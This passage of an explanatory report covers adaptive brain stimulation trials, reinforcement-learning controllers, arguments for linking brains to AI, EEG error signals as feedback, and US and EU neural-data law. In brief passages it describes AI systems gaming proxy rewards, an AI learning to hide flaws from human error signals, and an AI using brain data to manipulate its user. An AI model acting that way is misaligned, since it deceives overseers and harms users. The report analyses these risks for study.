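| Met the trial's goal | 79% | 91% |
| More on-time than with continuous stimulation | 13 people | 22 people |
| Less on-time than with continuous stimulation | 16 people | 13 people |

The version with two thresholds added an average of about 1.4 hours of on-time a day, but this varied widely between people. Participants knew when they had left continuous stimulation, so their expectations may have affected their diaries. The analysis left out about a third of those enrolled because they couldn't tolerate adaptive stimulation or their brain signals were too poor. Of the 45 who entered the long-term phase, 44 stayed on it, but their quality-of-life scores didn't change. All but one of the side effects from stimulation went away during setup. The energy saving was only 11 to 15 percent, and recording brain signals can raise a device's power use by up to 15 percent.

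Some smaller trials had better controls. UCSF's *Taming Parkinson's Disease with Intelligent Brain Pacemakers* (2024) reports that adaptive stimulation reduced each person's most bothersome symptom by 50 percent in a blinded trial with four people. The system tracked gamma, a faster brain rhythm, instead of beta.

*Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease* (Louie, Balakid and colleagues, June 2026) described a system that changes the stimulation current within a single step, as one leg swings forward. Five people tried it in a clinic, and three then tested it at home without knowing which setting was on. They reported fewer falls than with continuous stimulation. The useful brain signal differed between patients, and sometimes between the two sides of one patient's brain. BCI, Decoded notes that some candidate settings caused temporary side effects,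 and that tuning took an average of 6.4 visits of about five hours each.

Adaptive stimulation helps some patients, but nobody has shown that it is generally better than continuous stimulation. Miao (2026) writes in a review that closed-loop systems have achieved "superior efficacy", but the results of the ADAPT-PD trial don't support so strong a claim.

### When the signal fails

In Tomorrow Edition's *The Pros and Cons of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* (2026), a patient called Benjamin, who had long promoted adaptive stimulation, described what happened when the biomarker stopped working. His implant often failed to detect a strong beta signal. Its software was designed to reduce stimulation when beta was weak, so it repeatedly lowered the current to the minimum his doctors had allowed, a level suitable for sleep. Over several weeks his speech became more slurred, he froze more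 often while walking, and he fell a few times. He couldn't adjust the range himself, so he switched the device back to continuous mode. This is one person's account, but it shows that a device can harm its user even when it follows its rule correctly.

The beta rhythm reflects symptoms imperfectly, even when the device records it well. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that it explains only about 17 to 20 percent of the differences in movement symptoms between patients. It may track changes within one patient better, which is what adaptive stimulation requires. But it is a poor measure of tremor and is only weakly and inconsistently related to mood and thinking. Heartbeats and body movements can also interfere with the recording and trigger the wrong response. Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) found that this interference sometimes made the device adapt wrongly in their study of eight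 patients, six of whom still chose to stay on adaptive stimulation.

Treatment can also change the brain signals that a controller relies on. In *Activity-dependent adaptive deep brain stimulation improves gait in Parkinson’s disease*, Scafa, de Seta and colleagues (2026) recorded these signals from 35 people as they sat, stood and walked. The signals differed much less between activities when people received medication and stimulation together, so a controller trained on untreated patients might perform badly once treatment began.

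### What a learning algorithm adds

Unlike a threshold rule, which doesn't change over time, a reinforcement-learning controller tries different stimulation settings and learns which ones produce the most reward. It uses features of the brain signal to adjust the current, frequency or pulse width, and is usually rewarded for lowering both a biomarker and energy use. This could save many hours of manual tuning and find combinations of settings that a doctor wouldn't try.

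*Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (Gao, 2023) describes controllers trained on past clinical data. The researchers estimated each controller's performance from historical records before using it, then tested the method in four patients during monthly clinic visits. It controlled symptoms as well as continuous stimulation did and used significantly less energy. The researchers also checked the patients' symptoms and asked for their ratings, rather than relying on the biomarker alone.

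Several newer controllers have run only on simulated brains. Gupta, Carter and colleagues, in *Bandit Algorithms for Deep Brain Stimulation* (2026), and Ravivarapu and colleagues, in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Controller for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (2025), judged their controllers mainly by beta suppression and energy use. *In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation* (2025) uses beta power as its measure of "brain health" and proposes that the algorithm could keep learning in live patients. These simulations don't model side effects such as irritability or gambling, so the tests can't show whether a controller causes harm that its reward doesn't measure.

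An experiment on 25 healthy volunteers shows how a reward can miss a delayed effect. Humaidan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A first realization of reinforcement learning-based closed-loop EEG-TMS*, had an algorithm time magnetic pulses to one of eight points in the cycle of a brain rhythm. The pulses made a hand muscle twitch, and the size of the twitch measured how excitable the movement pathway was. Over 400 trials, the algorithm received one of two rewards:

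- to increase excitability: current average twitch − 1.5 × baseline
- to decrease excitability: 0.7 × baseline − current average twitch

The algorithm succeeded when it was trained to make the twitches larger. When it was trained to make them smaller, they were no smaller than at baseline, and half an hour later they were significantly larger. The pulses may have strengthened the pathway regardless of their timing. The reward counted only the immediate response, so the algorithm could not learn from the later increase. The effect was small and the volunteers were healthy, but a patient who needed lower excitability could have ended up worse off.

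Some companies want AI to adjust brain stimulation more independently. In *How can we achieve the responsible development of brain-computer interfaces*, Carolina Aguilar, chief executive of INBRAIN Neuroelectronics, announced a collaboration with Microsoft. The companies will explore whether agentic AI, which plans and acts with little supervision, could learn from each patient's signals and adjust stimulation autonomously. This is an aim, and she reports no trial of it.

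### A better signal and a worse life

Suppose a controller's reward is the percentage fall in beta power minus 5 points for each milliampere of current. These made-up figures are for one patient:

| Current | Fall in beta | Reward | Mood and judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 mA | 40% | 30 | Normal |
| 2.5 mA | 50% | 37.5 | Normal |
| 3.0 mA | 60% | 45 | Sleeps little, spends recklessly |

The algorithm will choose 3.0 milliamperes. The patient may even move slightly better at that current, so a short movement test would support the choice. The reward could also subtract 30 × m, where m rates the harm to mood and judgement from 0 to 1. If m is 0.8 at 3.0 milliamperes and 0 at the lower currents, the reward at 3.0 milliamperes falls to 21, and the algorithm chooses 2.5 milliamperes instead.

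Measuring m is the hard part. Beta power doesn't measure it, and the patient's own rating may be misleading, because people who are becoming manic often feel wonderful. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch man whose conventional stimulator relieved his severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic. With it switched off, he was bedridden but could think clearly, and in that state he chose to live in a psychiatric hospital with the stimulator on. A controller that measured only his movement problems would have detected the improvement but not the mania.

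### Limits, override and audit

A fixed maximum current is the simplest protection. In the example above, a limit of 2.5 milliamperes would prevent the harm whatever the algorithm learned. But Benjamin's device never left its permitted range, so the minimum also has to be high enough for the patient to walk safely. The device should return to continuous stimulation when the signal disappears, and Koeglsperger and colleagues recommend continuous stimulation as the default for anyone without a reliable signal.

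A manual override helps when patients can tell that something is wrong. Participants in the UCSF trial could use a hand-held device to leave adaptive mode or turn off stimulation. Benjamin also wants patients to be able to change the range, so that they don't need an appointment for every small adjustment. Neither control would help much with mania, since the patient may not want to use it. Some patients should therefore name a relative or doctor in advance who can ask for a review.

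An audit can find slow changes that patients miss. The device would record its readings, its adjustments and its software version. A clinic could compare these with regular mood questionnaires, a relative's observations and data from a wearable sensor. If beta power kept falling while the patient slept less and argued more, the doctor would have a reason to change the reward. New versions of a learned controller could go through the process Gao describes, with a test on stored data and then supervised use, before running at home. This would slow learning, but most Parkinson's symptoms don't change so fast that the controller has to update its own rules overnight.

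### Personality and agency

Doctors and ethicists disagree about how often brain stimulation changes who a person is. In 2006 Michael Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed 29 people with Parkinson's disease before and after surgery for deep brain stimulation (DBS). Their movement improved greatly, but 19 struggled with how they saw themselves or their bodies, and some said they no longer felt like themselves. In *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* (2018), Frederic Gilbert and colleagues searched more than 1,500 articles and found very little primary evidence for such changes. They concluded that ethicists had built a large debate on a few cases and probably overestimated the problem.

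The two papers partly measure different things. An interview can reveal that someone feels like a stranger to their family, even if their score on a personality questionnaire stays the same. The cause of a change is also hard to establish. Parkinson's disease affects mood and motivation, and its drugs can cause compulsive gambling. Patients often reduce those drugs after surgery, which can leave them apathetic. A sudden recovery may also upset a marriage that had adapted to illness. Cases like the Dutch man's, in which symptoms come and go with the current, are good evidence that stimulation can cause serious changes, but they don't show how common those changes are.

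Trials of adaptive stimulation are too small to settle this. NIH's *Personalized deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* reports no increase in depression or anxiety among the four people in the UCSF trial, but four people are too few to rule out even a problem that affects half of all patients. Larger trials could ask patients and relatives the same questions before surgery and for years afterwards, and compare adaptive with continuous stimulation without telling them which is on.

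Stimulation can also increase a person's agency, since someone who can walk and speak again has more choices. Adaptive devices raise a further concern, because patients may not know whether a change in mood came from their own lives or from an adjustment the device made minutes earlier. A record of adjustments that patients can read would help with this too.

### Devices without support

Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, had an implant that recorded her brain activity, without stimulating her brain, and warned her of coming seizures. She told researchers that it had become part of her and given her the confidence to live normally. Surgeons removed it when its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, although she wanted to keep it. In a 2023 paper about her case, Gilbert and colleagues argued that removing such a device against a person's wishes might violate their rights.

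Other patients keep hardware that nobody maintains. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2022 that Second Sight had stopped supporting its retinal implants, which more than 350 people had received. If a part failed, users could lose their artificial vision and still have the implant in their eye.

Adaptive stimulators depend on continuing support even more, because doctors have to review their thresholds as the disease, the medication and the brain signal change. Without these reviews, a patient could lose the benefit even if every component still worked. Sponsors could set aside money before surgery for batteries, programming equipment and removal. They could also make sure any trained clinic can switch the implant to continuous stimulation without the manufacturer's servers.

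### Images and sentences that drive the brain

AI can also change brain activity through the eyes. In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (2019), Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo recorded from the visual area V4 in macaques. They trained a digital twin of the neurons, then used it to adjust an image's pixels until the predicted activity at one recording site was as high as possible. The images, which looked like abstract textures, typically raised activity at the target site about 40 percent above its highest response to natural images. The researchers also tried to activate one site while keeping its neighbours quiet, and partly succeeded.

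Greta Tuckute and colleagues did something similar with language in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024). Five people read 1,000 sentences during fMRI scans, and the researchers trained a model based on GPT-2 XL to predict how strongly the brain's language areas would respond. They then searched about 1.8 million existing sentences for ones predicted to produce very strong or very weak responses, and showed these to new participants. Responses were about 86 percent above the average for the original sentences when the prediction was strong, and about 98 percent below it when the prediction was weak.

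These are large effects on brain activity, but neither experiment changed or measured a belief. The sentences that produced strong responses were often strange, such as "Buy sell signals remains a particular", and probably took more effort to process. "We were sitting on the couch" produced a weak response because it was easy to process, and readers still understood it. We can learn little from the language network's average activity about whether a person agrees with a sentence, since a claim and its denial might activate it equally. The monkey experiment tested only immediate neural responses, and the monkeys had to keep their eyes still while an image appeared in the right place.

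### Enhancement and manipulation

Using closed-loop stimulation to improve healthy people's abilities is still exploratory, as Miao acknowledges. Animal experiments show how difficult it is to choose a goal for the stimulation. *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement* describes an algorithm that found, for each of six rats, a current setting that shortened reaction times on a task that required switching between rules. But a faster response is only one part of good judgement, and a person who decided faster might also decide more rashly.

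The line between therapy and enhancement can be unclear even for one patient. In 2012, Matthis Synofzik and colleagues described a German man whose brain stimulator treated his obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. At higher voltages he felt extremely happy, and he asked his doctor to leave the device set slightly higher than his treatment required. The doctor refused. An algorithm rewarded for the patient's reported happiness would probably have kept the higher setting. For healthy people, the benefit would also have to justify the risks of surgery, unless they used a weaker method that stimulates the brain from outside the skull.

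No published experiment has used stimulation to give someone a chosen political opinion or a specific false belief. Today's electrodes affect large groups of neurons, and nobody knows which pattern of activity would represent such a belief in a particular person. Cruder manipulation is more plausible. Someone who controlled a patient's stimulator, whether through a security flaw or with legitimate access, might be able to make the patient apathetic, impulsive or unusually cheerful. That could affect how the patient votes, what they buy or what they sign.

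## Would linking brains to AI help people keep control of it?

Someone with access to a person's brain implant could use it to manipulate them. Elon Musk and Sam Altman have nonetheless argued, partly on safety grounds, that people should connect their brains to AI. They think a close enough link would stop humanity from losing out to more intelligent machines.

### The merge argument

Musk explained why he founded Neuralink in interviews for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future* (2017). He expected AI to far surpass human intelligence, and feared that a small group would monopolise it or that nobody would be able to control it. His warnings had made no difference, so he wanted to tie AI to the will of as many people as possible. He chose brain interfaces over genetics because children take twenty years to grow up, and he didn't think there was that much time. Bashkansky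 (2026), in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, quotes his boldest claim from the same article, that with a tight enough link the AI "wouldn't be 'other'". It would relate to a person's cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system, a group of older brain structures involved in emotion and motivation.

In *The Merge*, an essay from the same year, Altman argued that if two species both want to be dominant, they will fight, so a merge was "probably our best-case scenario". He defined a merge loosely enough to include both electrodes in the brain and a close friendship with a chatbot, and he thought phones and social media had already begun the process. In a later, milder essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, he expects that some people will choose to "plug in" while many others live much as they do now.

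These arguments combine four claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

- **Communication:** a brain interface would let people exchange information with AI much faster.
- **Intelligence:** people with an interface would think better.
- **Interests:** a linked AI would want what its user wants.
- **Oversight:** people would find it easier to notice and stop harmful behaviour by AI.

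In January 2026, OpenAI joined the first funding round of Merge Labs, the ultrasound company. Its statement about the investment, *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), relies mainly on the first argument, describing BCIs as a natural way for anyone to interact with AI. It also mentions human ability and agency, but doesn't claim that the devices would help people control a superhuman system.

The round raised $252 million, according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026), and the other investors included Bain Capital and the video game developer Gabe Newell. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs* notes that nobody outside the deal knows how much of it came from OpenAI. Altman runs OpenAI and is also a co-founder and board member of Merge Labs. OpenAI says he co-founded it in a personal capacity, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer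 interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cites an earlier Financial Times report that he would not invest his own money. Musk likewise founded both Neuralink and an AI company, xAI. Both men therefore help build the technology they warn about and promote a product that is supposed to protect people from it. Their arguments could still be right, but both men have an obvious interest in people accepting them.

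Merge Labs says it is thinking "in decades rather than years". That timescale is sensible for a company that wants to replace electrodes with molecules and sound, but it fits badly with Musk's original reason for choosing brain interfaces, which was that time was short. Musk told Wait But Why that people without disabilities might use the technology in 8 to 10 years, which meant 2027 at the latest. Neuralink is still testing its implant in people with severe paralysis.

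### How many bits a second?

Information theory measures communication in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. English text carries only about one bit per character, because a reader can usually guess much of what comes next. Counting the space, a word has about six characters, so

bits per second = words per minute × 6 / 60

| Channel | Words per minute | Bits per second |
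|---|---|---|
| UC Davis speech implant, 2024 | 32 | 3.2 |
| The same man's everyday use | 56 | 5.6 |
| Fast typing | 120 | 12 |
| Speech | 150 | 15 |
| Silent reading | 240 | 24 |

For anyone who can talk, the implant would be slower than speech. In 2017, Facebook promised a skullcap within two years that would transmit 100 words a minute, which is still slower than speech. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* treated that promise with scepticism, and Facebook gave up on the headset in 2021.

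Future implants will be faster, but there may be a limit that electrodes can't remove. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected measurements of human performance and found that most were around 10 bits a second. An expert typist, for example, produces 10 bits a second. They count only differences that matter to the task, such as which key is pressed but not how hard.

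Their best evidence that fingers aren't the bottleneck comes from people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements. One record holder inspected his for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold, so he took in

65 bits / 5.5 seconds ≈ 12 bits per second

while hardly needing to move. He then needed slightly longer to turn the cube. If slow hands were holding back a much faster mind, the inspection should have taken a small fraction of the total time.

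The figure of 10 bits a second is only an order of magnitude. Zheng and Meister's table lists reading at 28 to 45 bits a second and recognising objects at 30 to 50. Paradromics, a company developing a speech implant, calculates that describing a person's posture takes far more. With 14 groups of joints, 10 positions for each and 10 updates a second, it takes 14 × log₂(10) × 10, or about 465 bits a second. But this calculation treats every position as equally likely and independent of the last, and an elbow can't move at random. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski made a better version of the objection in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025). They argued that the low figure describes deliberate, conscious choices and leaves out the fast unconscious control that keeps a person upright. That control matters a lot for a prosthetic leg, but much less for telling an AI system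 what to do, which is a deliberate choice.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, adds that these measurements all come from people using ordinary bodies, so a faster stream of plans might exist inside the brain, but nobody has measured one. Jiang distinguishes the signals an interface records from the information a decoder can extract, and both from what a person means to say. If each of the UC Davis implant's 256 electrodes produces 30,000 samples a second at 16 bits each, the implant records about 120 million bits a second, while the man's sentences contain about 6 bits a second. More electrodes can make those 6 bits more reliable, and perhaps raise the rate to 10 or 15, but they can't make him decide what to say any faster.

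Musk put human output even lower in 2024, at an average of less than one bit a second over a whole day, according to a quote in *Human–AI symbiosis*, a page on the unofficial site Musk Wiki. That is about right. Matthias Mehl and colleagues found in 2007 that people speak roughly 16,000 words a day, which comes to 1.1 bits a second. But saying that many words takes less than two hours at normal speed. The average is low mainly because people spend most of the day not talking, so a faster channel would leave it almost unchanged.

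People also don't need many bits to direct a capable AI. "Fix the failing test" has 20 characters, or about 20 bits, and could give a coding agent an hour of work because the agent already has the code. Jiang similarly points out that in conversation, a few words can convey a lot to someone who shares the background. Giving the AI more context would usually save more effort than giving its user a faster way to send words.

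### Understanding is slower than talking

Bostrom raised most of these problems in *Superintelligence*, before Neuralink existed. A healthy person can get most of an implant's benefits by looking at a screen, without the surgery. The retina sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and the visual cortex is already very good at interpreting them. Putting more data into the brain wouldn't make anyone think faster unless engineers also upgraded the parts that interpret it, which make up nearly all of the brain. By then they would have built an artificial general intelligence, which could run just as well outside the body.

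He also doubted that brains could exchange thoughts directly, because each brain represents ideas in its own way. This objection is weaker now that decoders can learn to translate one person's brain activity into another's format. But the recipient still has to understand the result. Someone who receives a complicated proof through an implant, for example, still has to work out whether it is correct.

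Overseeing AI mostly consists of reading and checking its output. If an agent writes 50 words a second for an hour, a person reading 240 words a minute would need twelve and a half hours to read it all, and longer to check it. A brain interface would help only if it sped up the checking, and no existing device does that.

The same problem arises when a person has to approve each action. With made-up times, one decision might take

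1 s (AI proposes) + 60 s (person thinks) + 10 s (person replies) = 71 s

An interface that made the reply instantaneous would reduce this to 61 seconds, but removing the person would reduce it to 1 second. Companies that compete on speed would therefore have a strong reason to remove the person, however good the interface was. Zheng and Meister write that our ancestors chose an environment "where the world is slow enough to make survival possible" (quoted in Caltech's *Thinking Slowly*), but an economy run by fast AI systems might not be slow enough.

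Defenders of human oversight can answer that nobody needs to approve everything. People could set rules in advance, check a sample of the work and require a delay before any action that can't be undone. They could easily do all of this with a keyboard. The case for a brain interface is strongest when seconds matter and the judgement is simple, as when someone must stop a robot arm that is about to hit a person.

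Some advocates want to remove the checking instead. Bashkansky, who left OpenAI in July 2026 for Conduit, a start-up trying to turn thoughts into text without surgery, describes her hopes as a "human-in-the-loop" future. She imagines a morning in 2027 when a headband decodes her vague reactions to a chart every ten seconds and automatically sends them to an AI agent as instructions. While making coffee, she briefly thinks about a lunch the next day, and the agent starts updating a chart for it. This might be delightful to use, but she never chose to give that instruction. Jiang argues that a decoded state counts as a person's expression only once they have recognised and authorised it. A person whose passing thoughts start tasks has less control over an agent than someone who has to type.

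### Does a link create shared interests?

Better communication alone would not prevent the conflict between two species that Altman describes, just as a faster phone line would not end the rivalry between two companies. A brain link could give an AI more information about what its user wants, but whether the AI uses that information to help the user depends on its training.

Musk's comparison with the limbic system is interesting because the cortex is better at planning than the older parts of the brain, yet much of its planning serves their drives for food, comfort and company. If Byrnes is right about the brain, this is because the older parts supply the rewards that the cortex learns from, and nerve fibres alone wouldn't be enough. The equivalent for AI would be to let a person's brain supply the system's reward, which is a proposal about training rather than bandwidth. But the older parts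 of the brain drive people towards sugar and approval as well as the things they value on reflection, so an AI that served those drives faithfully could be very good at tempting people.

A link can also let AI influence people. Altman admitted in *The Merge* that he found it very hard to resist recommendation algorithms, which reached him only through a screen. An AI that could also read his reactions from his brain would learn much faster which messages influenced him. If the interface could stimulate his brain too, the AI could change his mood directly, without anyone hacking the device.

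Designers could reduce this risk by building interfaces that only read brain activity and by preventing the AI from seeing anything the user hasn't confirmed. But the further they go, the more the device resembles a keyboard, because the risk comes from the same close connection that the argument for merging with AI depends on.

Even if linked AIs did serve their users, it would matter who had the links. Musk wanted AI to follow the combined will of a large number of humans, but very few people have implants so far. If only a few people had links, the result would be closer to the monopoly he feared. Dean Ball, who favours a merge, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* that augmenting our brains is probably the only way to keep up with AI. He worries most that people may not be able to opt out.

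### Making people smarter, given enough time

Intelligence amplification means improving people's ability to think with better tools, drugs, genetics or implants. It is the best reply to Bostrom's objections because it targets understanding, and Bostrom took it seriously. He accepted that smarter researchers would build dangerous AI sooner, but he thought they might help even more with controlling it. He reasoned that AI developers can learn from failed experiments, while control of a superintelligence may have to work the first time and so requires foresight, which greater intelligence should improve.

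The idea predates Silicon Valley's version of it. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded his working hours and found that he spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, by finding data or plotting graphs. Computers have since taken over much of that work without being connected to anyone's brain. Ball concedes that a breakthrough in ordinary interface design might be all we need.

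There is some evidence that implants can improve memory. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus of epilepsy patients while they memorised pictures, then stimulated it with patterns based on each patient's own activity during successful trials. The patients' recall improved by about 35 percent. But the experiment involved only a few patients and one laboratory task, and epilepsy often damages memory. It also didn't test whether the stimulation would help a healthy person understand something difficult.

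Skills would be even harder to install. Jiang gives the example of piano playing, which depends on the pianist's own hands, muscles and hearing as well as their cortex. A pattern of activity copied from one pianist's brain wouldn't suit another's body. Stimulation might speed up practice, but it wouldn't replace it. Jiang leaves open whether an interface could one day write facts into memory.

Genetic methods might produce larger gains, but they are slow. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos could raise IQ by about 11 points if scientists could predict intelligence well from DNA. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that the gain would be about 2.5 points with the predictors available then. A child conceived in 2027 would be unlikely to do useful research before the late 2040s.

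Whether these methods can help therefore depends on how soon dangerous AI arrives. If it arrives in the next few years, only better software will be ready. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for halting the development of superintelligence, suggest using the time gained to make people smarter. Their plan is at least consistent, because a halt would provide the decades this needs, whereas Musk's plan has to work without one.

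### Brain signals as feedback

A much narrower proposal is to use the brain's reactions to train or supervise AI. When people notice a mistake, whether their own or a machine's, the voltage on their scalp changes in a characteristic way within about half a second. EEG can detect this change, called an error-related potential, without the person having to press or say anything.

In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control* (2015), Iñaki Iturrate and colleagues used people's brain responses to errors to train machines. Twelve people watched a device move step by step and judged whether each step brought it closer to a target. A decoder classified their brain response after each step, and a reinforcement-learning program treated "error" as a penalty. A cursor-like device, a simulated robot arm and a real one all learned to reach the targets from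 these signals alone.

In a more unsettling 2016 experiment by Thorsten Zander and colleagues, volunteers watched a cursor jump around a grid while a computer used their brain responses to steer it towards a target. They didn't know they had any influence over it. The experiment showed that a machine can learn what people want without any deliberate input from them. The brain response grew steadily the further a jump departed from what the person expected, so the computer was measuring violated expectations, which aren't always mistakes.

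Brain signals seem to work best for stopping a robot when they are combined with a more reliable signal. In 2018 Joseph DelPreto and colleagues had people supervise a robot that was choosing where to drill. EEG detected when the person noticed a mistake, and muscle sensors on the arm detected a gesture that directed the robot to the right place. The robot's accuracy rose from 70 percent to over 97 percent. Much of the improvement came from the gesture, because an error signal indicates that something is wrong but not what to do instead.

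Single error signals are also noisy, and decoders typically classify 70 to 80 percent of them correctly. If half of a machine's actions are mistakes and a fraction p of the labels are wrong, each label carries

1 + p · log₂(p) + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. A decoder that is wrong a quarter of the time provides 0.19 bits per action. A person pressing a button who slips 2 percent of the time provides 0.86. It would take between four and five brain responses to match one press of a button.

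The noise causes more trouble when mistakes are rare, as they should be in any system fit for use. Suppose an AI takes 1,000 actions and 10 are wrong. A decoder that catches 80 percent of mistakes and gives a false alarm on 20 percent of correct actions would flag 8 mistakes and 198 correct actions, so people would soon switch it off.

Ordinary human feedback is also noisy. When Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on people's rankings of answers in 2022, the people they hired agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. Their task was very different from decoding EEG signals, although the rate looks similar to an EEG decoder's accuracy. OpenAI's workers compared whole answers and had time to read them and change their minds. An error signal follows a particular moment, and someone reading a misleading report may have no single moment of noticing that something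 is wrong. The decoder's mistakes would also add to any disagreement between people.

Like other human feedback, brain feedback depends on what the person notices. Someone who misses a subtle flaw in some code will produce no error signal, so an AI trained to avoid error signals could learn to make its flaws harder to notice. Developers could limit this by using the signal only to flag possible errors and never as a reward, so that training doesn't teach the AI to evade it.

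The most promising uses are therefore fast physical tasks, such as a robot working beside a person whose hands are full, and assistants for people who can't press a button. For other users, developers should compare the headset with a button, using the same people, task and amount of time. If the button trains the system just as well, there is little reason to collect brain data.

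## Which laws and standards cover neural data and AI-driven brain devices?

A company that collects brain data may have to follow rules about the data, the device, the AI system and the user's fundamental rights. No country covers all of these in one law, and there are wide gaps between the rules. For example, a company needs a medical regulator's approval to sell speech implants, but may not need any approval to sell a headset meant to improve concentration.

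### Data

HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, covers hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but not most companies that sell headsets directly to the public. Colorado's legislators cited this gap when they passed the first state law on neural data, *House Bill 24-1058* (2024). They also argued that people can't choose which neural information a device picks up and are unlikely to understand what future software could decode from it.

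Four more states have followed. In 2026, *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (Pluribus News) reported that Delaware's legislature had also passed a bill, but the governor had not yet signed it.

| State | Nervous system covered | Who must comply | In force from | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Central and peripheral | Businesses with enough customers to fall under the state's privacy act | August 2024 | Opt-in |
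| California | Central and peripheral | Businesses above thresholds for revenue or data | January 2025 | Limited right to opt out |
| Montana | Central and peripheral | Organisations that sell genetic tests or handle genetic data | October 2025 | Opt-in |
| Connecticut | Central only | Any business in the state that controls sensitive data | July 2026 | Opt-in |
| Vermont | Central only | Businesses with sensitive data on at least 3,000 consumers | January 2028 | Opt-in, with limits on later use |

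*Neural Data State Tracker Chart* (Spivack and Victory, 2025) gives Connecticut's definition of neural data as any information generated by measuring the activity of the central nervous system, which is the brain and spinal cord. California's definition also includes the peripheral nervous system, the nerves that connect the brain and spinal cord to the rest of the body. A wristband that detects nerve signals to the hand would therefore probably fall under California's definition but not Connecticut's. California's definition excludes anything a company has "inferred from nonneural information", such as a guess about someone's mood based on their typing.

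Colorado's law may cover little neural data. It protects neural data as a type of "biological data", which it defines as data that a company uses, or intends to use, to identify people. Victory (2025) points out in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* that companies rarely use brain signals for this. However, the text supports a broader reading, because the definition of neural data has no such condition and the legislature declared that neural data always contains information that may link it to a particular person. A court would have to decide which reading is right.

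Montana's *SB 163* (2025) added neural data to a genetic-privacy law but kept the old definition of an "entity", apparently by mistake. As a result, a headset company that has nothing to do with genetics may have no duties to its customers under the law. The rules are strict for entities that are covered. These entities need separate consent before passing data to a named third party, and their customers have a right to have their data deleted. The limits on government apply regardless of the definition, so police need a warrant or a court-issued subpoena to search a consumer neurotechnology database, unless the person has waived their privacy.

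California has the broadest definition of neural data but weaker duties. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025), Colorado requires consent in advance, while Californians can only opt out of some uses and can't opt out of those needed to provide a product they requested. But California's law, unlike Colorado's, protects employees. According to Victory, California's stricter rules apply only when a business uses the data to infer characteristics about a person.

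Vermont's law deals most directly with reuse. *From Maple to Mind Taps*, by the law firm Cooley (2026), explains that even with consent, a company may use neural data only as reasonably necessary for the purposes it collected the data for. A company could arguably use recordings from a concentration app to improve that app's own AI. Licensing them to an advertiser would be harder to justify, though the company might try to get around the limit by naming advertising as a purpose from the start.

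State attorneys general enforce most of these laws, and California also has a privacy agency. Until mid-2029, Vermont's attorney general will have to give companies 60 days to correct fixable violations. None of the five laws lets users sue over neural data in the way that some proposed laws would. Cooley's (2026) survey of bills from early 2026 lists two in Illinois that would give individuals that right. No state appears to have announced an enforcement action over neural data.

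California has since added a workplace rule, Assembly Bill 1883, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026) explains that employers may not use AI surveillance tools to collect neural data or infer employees' emotions, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. The law makes an exception for safety, and the main workplace use of neural data today is detecting fatigue. Jefferson Public Radio's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) describes headbands that monitor how alert truck drivers and miners are, which employers could probably keep using under the exception.

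California's governor vetoed a proposed broad ban on sales of sensitive data, calling it "a step too far" (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*).

Congress has not passed a neural-data law. The proposed MIND Act, the *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025*, would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) study neural data and identify gaps in existing law. According to Inside Privacy (2025), the White House science office would also write guidance on how federal agencies use neurotechnology. The bill would not itself give consumers new rights. PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025* still listed it in a Senate committee in June 2026. The FTC can already act against companies that deceive customers about their data.

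The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all information about identifiable people, including what a company infers about them, so it applies to neural data even though it doesn't mention the term. It binds companies anywhere in the world that offer products to people in the EU. A company needs a legal basis for using the data, and for health data it usually needs explicit consent. EEG recorded to detect depression is health data, but a concentration score may not be. Regulators can fine companies up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

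### Devices

In the United States, whether a product is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. If it is meant to diagnose or treat a disease, or to change how the body works, the FDA regulates it according to its risk. Paradromics needed the agency's permission to test its speech implant in people. Precision Neuroscience obtained clearance for its temporary array by showing that it was substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. Medtronic's adaptive stimulator needed premarket approval, the strictest route, which requires evidence that a device is safe and effective.

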